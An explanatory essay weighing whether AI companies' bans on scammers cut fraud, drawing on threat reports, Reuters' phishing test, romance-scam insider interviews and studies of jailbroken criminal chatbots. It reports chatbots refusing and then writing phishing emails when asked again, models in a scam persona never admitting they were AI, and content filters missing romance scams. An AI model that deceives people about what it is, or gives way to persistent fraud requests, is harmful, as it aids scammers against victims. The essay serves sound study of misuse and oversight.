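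For the same reason, the companies' admissions of failure deserve more weight than the successes they report. Anthropic did not have to reveal that Claude stayed in persona with people in distress. It also wrote that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in several Chinese surveillance cases. In one of them, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user kept asking.

Outsiders can check little of what the companies report. Anthropic published web domains and app names for GTG-15001, so anyone can look for traces of the apps, but the conversations remain with the company. Outside checks can change a company's assessment, as happened with OpenAI's account of "Stop News". OpenAI had judged the operation's reach partly by its apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and independent researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operation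 had exploited technical flaws to put its articles on those sites. The researchers could check this because the articles were on public websites, whereas scammers mostly talk to their victims in private chats.

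## Whether scammers simply use whatever tool is available

A ban protects people only if the banned scammer then does less harm. If the scammer can easily switch to another model, the fraud continues. Threat reports can't establish whether this happens, because a provider can't see what a scammer does after it closes the account.

A banned scammer can open a new account, move to another company's closed model, download an open-weight model, buy one of the chatbots that criminals sell to each other, or go back to scripts and human translators. If they move to another closed model, that company can still catch them, and the one that banned them can warn it. If they download a model and run it themselves, no AI company can see what they do with it.

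### Operations that use several models

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the operations it disrupted increasingly appeared to use more than one AI model. Its examples came from propaganda and hacking. One group of Chinese-speaking users had ChatGPT draft phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. The group also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead.

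The studio behind GTG-15001 used several models and gave each a separate job. That is different from replacing a model after a ban, but people who already work with several models have less to learn when one provider bans them.

A case from February 2026 comes closer to showing a refused user turning to other tools, although it was not a scam. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, and OpenAI inferred from them that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The wider effort appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own computers.

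An organisation of that size could probably have planned the campaign without AI. Scam centres also have large staffs and written scripts, but they have to make a profit, so a slower or more expensive method may hurt them more than a police force.

Anthropic reported a similar limit in September 2026, again in a case that did not involve fraud. A subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban interrupted the design work but did not affect the system already in use, which ran on local models. Likewise, a scammer who loses access to a model keeps the scripts, websites and forged documents already made with it.

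### Whether another chatbot would do the same work

In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reported on a test of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Reporters asked them for phishing emails aimed at older Americans. Most refused when the request was openly fraudulent, but the reporters eventually got such emails from all six.

The chatbots were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request, then fulfilled it a few minutes later in a new conversation. Claude and Gemini consistently refused one request that ChatGPT and Meta AI refused at first but later accepted. Safeguards differed between companies, but a scammer needs only one chatbot that complies.

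Reuters then worked with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, to send nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers in California. The emails came from five of the chatbots, because the group was too small to test Gemini's as well. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link. Two of the emails that drew clicks came from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude. Reuters said it had picked the most persuasive messages from several dozen, and warned that the test could not rank the chatbots.

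The test had no comparison group that received emails written by people, so it can't show that AI made the messages more effective. Proofpoint, a security company, found that 5.8% of simulated phishing emails fooled its clients' employees, but those emails went to different people, who weren't selected in the same way. Heiding's earlier study is more useful here, because it found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could be as effective with university students as emails written by people. If so, AI mainly saves the scammer time and money.

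These results are for chatbots as they were in 2025. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters told it about the test, and other companies may have changed their models since. All six chatbots were online services, so the test shows how easily a scammer could switch between companies but provides little evidence about switching to a downloaded model.

### What scam workers use

Reuters also interviewed three people who had been forced to work in scam centres. They said they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, to role-play and to answer victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo from Kenya, spent about four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand. He called ChatGPT "the most-used AI tool to help scammers do their thing".

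A much larger set of interviews supports him. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts.

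Researchers added questions about AI in late 2024 and put them to 34 people, all of whom said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Thirty said that workers hid their location to access ChatGPT. Managers also strictly forbade Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

These managers preferred one model and accepted some inconvenience to use it, rather than simply using whatever tool was available. Their reason for avoiding Chinese models applies mainly to online services, since a model on a scam centre's own computer need not send anything to its developer. The managers may not have known this, or may not have wanted the trouble of running a model themselves.

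The centres would still have their workers if they lost access to a model. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the early work of finding targets and gaining their trust. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through the API, and that this was the main obstacle to full automation. All 145 insiders said that senior staff took over when it was time to extract the money. A ban could therefore slow the messages, or push managers to demand longer hours from captive workers, without stopping the scam.

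#### A test of automated conversation

The same researchers tested whether a model could build trust by itself. They recruited 36 volunteers, mainly through a university. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew. The remaining 22 each spent seven days exchanging WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o for supporting tasks.

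On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of participants, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also reported trusting the program more, and they sent it most of their messages.

The gap between 46% and 18% comes to about six of the 22 participants. Some of the gap may be due to the apps, because the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the program recommended a productivity app. The human partners lacked a real scammer's experience, and participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone money.

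The experiment is good evidence that a model can keep up a friendly deception for a week. It does not show that scammers need a closed model to do this, because the researchers did not test an open-weight model as the partner. They also gave the program's persona to three closed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and repeatedly asked each whether it was an AI. None ever admitted it, so in this respect a scammer could have used any of the three.

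#### A test of filters

Gressel and colleagues also ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of the filters correctly identified any of them. OpenAI's filter flagged almost 19%, but for the wrong reasons, once labeling a friendly joke as harassment. Meta's filter caught nearly 98% of invented tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands.

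GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and the filters were tools the companies offer to software developers, so the results don't measure the companies' internal monitoring. OpenAI and Google designed their filters mainly to catch abusive language. Still, the results suggest why providers also need investigators to find romance scams.

### The models behind criminal chatbots

Criminals also sell AI tools to one another, often promising that the tools will answer anything. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in 2025 that sellers on underground forums advertised almost every notable tool as able to help with phishing. If most of these tools ran on downloaded models, that would suggest that criminals already have a substitute that AI companies can't ban them from using.

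The first systematic study, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found that scammers do not simply use whatever tool is available. It searched nine underground markets and forums and found 14 services for sale. It also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, where people can publish their own chatbots. It identified the models behind them by inspecting code and network traffic, reading the projects' pages and, for three services, training a classifier to recognise each model's typical answers. The table compares its results with more recent findings.

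| Source | Tools examined | Models behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2023 data | 7 services for sale | 6 used OpenAI models, 1 used an open-weight model |
| Lin and colleagues, 2023 data | 198 free projects | 180 used OpenAI models, 16 used Anthropic models, 2 used an open-weight model |
| Cato Networks, 2025 | 2 chatbots advertised on BreachForums, a criminal forum | Grok (closed) and Mixtral (open-weight) |
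| Google, February 2026 | Xanthorox, a toolkit for hacking and phishing | Several commercial products, including Gemini |

The 2023 figures are mainly of historical interest. Four of the seven services relied on models with few or no restrictions, and three of those used one of two older OpenAI models that the company retired in January 2024. The count of free projects is probably also skewed towards closed models, because Poe and FlowGPT made commercial models easy to use.

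Many of the tools were poor. Lin and colleagues paid for three services and never received access. In a survey with 83 valid responses, people recognised 78% of the phishing emails from criminal chatbots, compared with 69% of older ones written by people. The researchers found no match for the chatbots' output among 71 real phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing websites. The lack of a match is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the tools, since a different request would have produced a different text.

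The newer findings are more mixed. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that Cato Networks, a security company, traced two chatbots to those companies' models. CyberScoop, covering the same research, described such tools as usually built from open-source models. That conflicts with the 2023 data, and the market may have changed as better open-weight models appeared.

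Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a custom AI that ran on its own servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it depended on commercial models, and concluded that criminals struggle to develop models of their own. But a scammer who wants to avoid bans can download an existing model, which is much easier than developing one.

### The visibility problem

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can publish cases because the scammers' requests pass through their servers. Nobody can publish the same kind of report about an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. Even if half of all scammers used downloaded models, the companies' reports would consist almost entirely of closed-model cases. The mix of cases in the reports therefore doesn't show that scammers prefer closed models or seldom use open-weight ones.

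Some use of open-weight models does leave a trace. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Russian state hackers had written malware that sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model. The malware probably used stolen credentials to reach Qwen through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models online. A hosting company can monitor and block such requests much as the provider of a closed model can. Only a scammer who runs the model on their own equipment avoids this oversight altogether.

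The interviews and the studies of criminal chatbots don't depend on what an AI company saw on its service, so they are better evidence of what scammers prefer. The interviews point clearly to ChatGPT. But a worker may call any chatbot "ChatGPT", and may not know which model runs inside a translation tool that the scam company built. Gressel and colleagues report that some of these companies have teams that build such tools. Studies of criminal markets can miss people who run a downloaded model for their own use, because they have no reason to advertise it.

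### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond the harm people could do with the tools they already have. Applying this idea to bans means comparing what a scammer does with a closed model to what the same scammer would do without it.

Suppose a scam centre takes $100,000 a month with ChatGPT and would take $95,000 with a downloaded model (both figures are invented). A permanent ban would prevent $5,000 of losses a month, even though the threat report would describe a $100,000 operation. If the centre instead had to use human translators and took only $60,000, the ban would prevent $40,000.

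Supporters of closed access can point out that a provider can also preserve evidence and warn the services through which scammers reach victims. A scammer who finds an equally good model the next day may still lose their WhatsApp accounts because of that warning. A provider can't do this when the scammer runs a downloaded model.

Criminals' behaviour also suggests that the substitutes are worse or less convenient. The GTG-15001 studio used resellers to get access to Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in stolen API keys, and the security company Sophos found posts offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok that quickly attracted interest. People seldom pay for something when they can download an equally good version for free. But the criminals may be paying only to avoid setting up a model themselves, which they could do if access became expensive enough.

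Sceptics can reply that most scammers need little from a model, since translating a chat or writing a friendly message doesn't take the most advanced AI. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. The dating-app personas ran on less capable versions of Claude. This makes it less likely that an open-weight model would have done much worse, though it doesn't prove that one would have done as well.

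OpenAI's view that distribution matters greatly, however much AI a scam uses, also supports the sceptics. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI noted that some AI-written propaganda posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. It thought much of the difference came from the popularity of the accounts that posted them. If the same is true of scams, closing a scammer's advertising account may do more good than blocking their access to a chatbot.

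In the hacking cases it published in October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the hackers abilities they couldn't have obtained from public sources. If that is right, the models added little danger, and banning the hackers did little to reduce their abilities. The models could still have saved them time, and time matters more in fraud, where one worker may be talking to dozens of people.

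Supporters of bans would need evidence that scammers still do worse after they have had time to find a substitute. Sceptics would need evidence that scammers actually switch and do about as well afterwards, since the availability of other models shows only that they could. WhatsApp could compare how many strangers a network contacted before and after it lost access to ChatGPT. Researchers could also repeat the seven-day conversation test with an open-weight model to see whether participants trusted it as much as they trusted Claude.
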